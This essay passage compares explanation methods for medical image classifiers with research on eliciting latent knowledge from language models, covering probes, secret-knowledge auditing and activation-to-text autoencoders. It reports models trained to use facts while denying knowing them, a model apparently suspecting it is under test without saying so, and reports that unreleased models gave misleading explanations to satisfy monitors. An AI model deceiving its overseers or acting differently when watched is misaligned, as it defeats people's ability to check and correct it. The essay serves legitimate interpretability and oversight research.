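The eyeliner and X-ray exposure attributes support their reply. Both classifiers would probably have scored well on new patients from the same clinics, because those patients would have worn similar make-up and had their X-rays taken in similar ways. StylEx gave researchers a specific reason to test the classifiers elsewhere. It also drew their attention to the pale eyelid margin as something to investigate, which an accuracy score could not have done.

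But Cinà and colleagues concede that images are a hard case. A doctor knows what it means when an explanation lists a patient's blood sugar, but when an explanation highlights an area that contains a kidney, nobody can be sure that the AI responded to the kidney. Their defence of explanations for individual patients is therefore weakest for medical images, especially when clinicians cannot see the feature.

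The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations should help people audit AI systems and catch their flaws and biases. Cinà and colleagues want much the same. The sceptics have the better case when a doctor is treating one patient and can't see the feature, because the doctor can't check the explanation. Explanations are more useful to developers, who can test them by altering the feature or collecting new data. Developers need to do this because a panel's suspicion of a confounder is as much a guess as its medical theories.

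The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the lack of scientific evidence linking a neural network to the thing it is supposed to be about is a greater obstacle to learning about the world from it than the network's complexity.

REDMOD's features have exact formulas, but nobody has shown what they correspond to in the pancreas, so by Sullivan's standard the model gives us little understanding of early cancer. We could learn more from a network whose calculations nobody can follow if researchers had good evidence linking its predictions to a change in the tissue. A successful trial of REDMOD would show that acting on its flags helps patients, but not what the model is detecting.

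### Latent knowledge in language models

Researchers now study latent knowledge in language models, which, unlike a retinal classifier, can answer questions in words. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the distinction between direct translators and human simulators, and proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality so that the model can later behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking it. This approach again relies on good behaviour extending from cases people can check to cases they can't.

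One approach is to look for the truth in a model's internal activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier experiments with "quirky" models in which probes recovered the right answers even when the models gave wrong ones. Such probes do roughly what a direct translator would do. *MechELK* (2026), a method that combines several ways of analysing activations, identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. However, researchers can count such successes only if they know the right answers themselves.

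Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, training models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model gave replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to work out the secret using various techniques. The most effective ones involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

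In these experiments, as in the tests of StylEx on cataracts, the researchers know what they should find. Such tests are a sensible way to eliminate bad methods. But a method that finds a fact someone deliberately trained into a model may not find knowledge that the model acquired by itself and that people have no words for.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from the AI company Anthropic that doesn't need known answers about what the activations contain. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone:

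activations → description → rebuilt activations

Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. As with StylEx, the reward doesn't depend on whether people find the explanation convincing. The researchers measure success with a calculation like R² in the colon cancer study. Their systems account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

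The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first train the two models on summaries of the text the original model was processing, then penalise large departures from the style of those summaries. The descriptions sometimes contain false details. For example, if the text mentions a historical dynasty, a description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, so the researchers give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words.

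The researchers also check the descriptions in other ways, much as a medical researcher might check a hidden feature. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers examined the training data and found prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

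In another test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the new endings were mostly "mouse" or "house". The result is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used, but the method clearly doesn't capture everything.

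The hardest case is whether a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't mention it, because nobody can observe the true answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often when the tests were made more realistic. They conclude that the method can detect unspoken suspicion. But the activations also contain information about the text itself, so the descriptions might instead reflect that a conversation looks artificial, which a reader could notice too. This is the human simulator problem again, and comparing realistic with unrealistic tests can't fully rule it out.

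Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and other members explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

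The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey notes that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Axios has reported that some unreleased models gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. No current method comes close to the standard Christiano and colleagues set, which is to work even in the worst case.

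Translating activations into text would be harder for a medical image classifier than for a language model. A language model already has words for most of what it processes, and a copy of it can learn to describe its activations. For a retinal classifier, researchers would have to attach a separate language model, which would have learned its vocabulary from what people have written about retinas. That model could probably describe a large optic disc or a narrow artery. But a feature that clinicians cannot see might well be in the part of the activations that cannot be reconstructed from the description. Researchers could at least measure how large that part is and test whether the classifier makes the same predictions without it.
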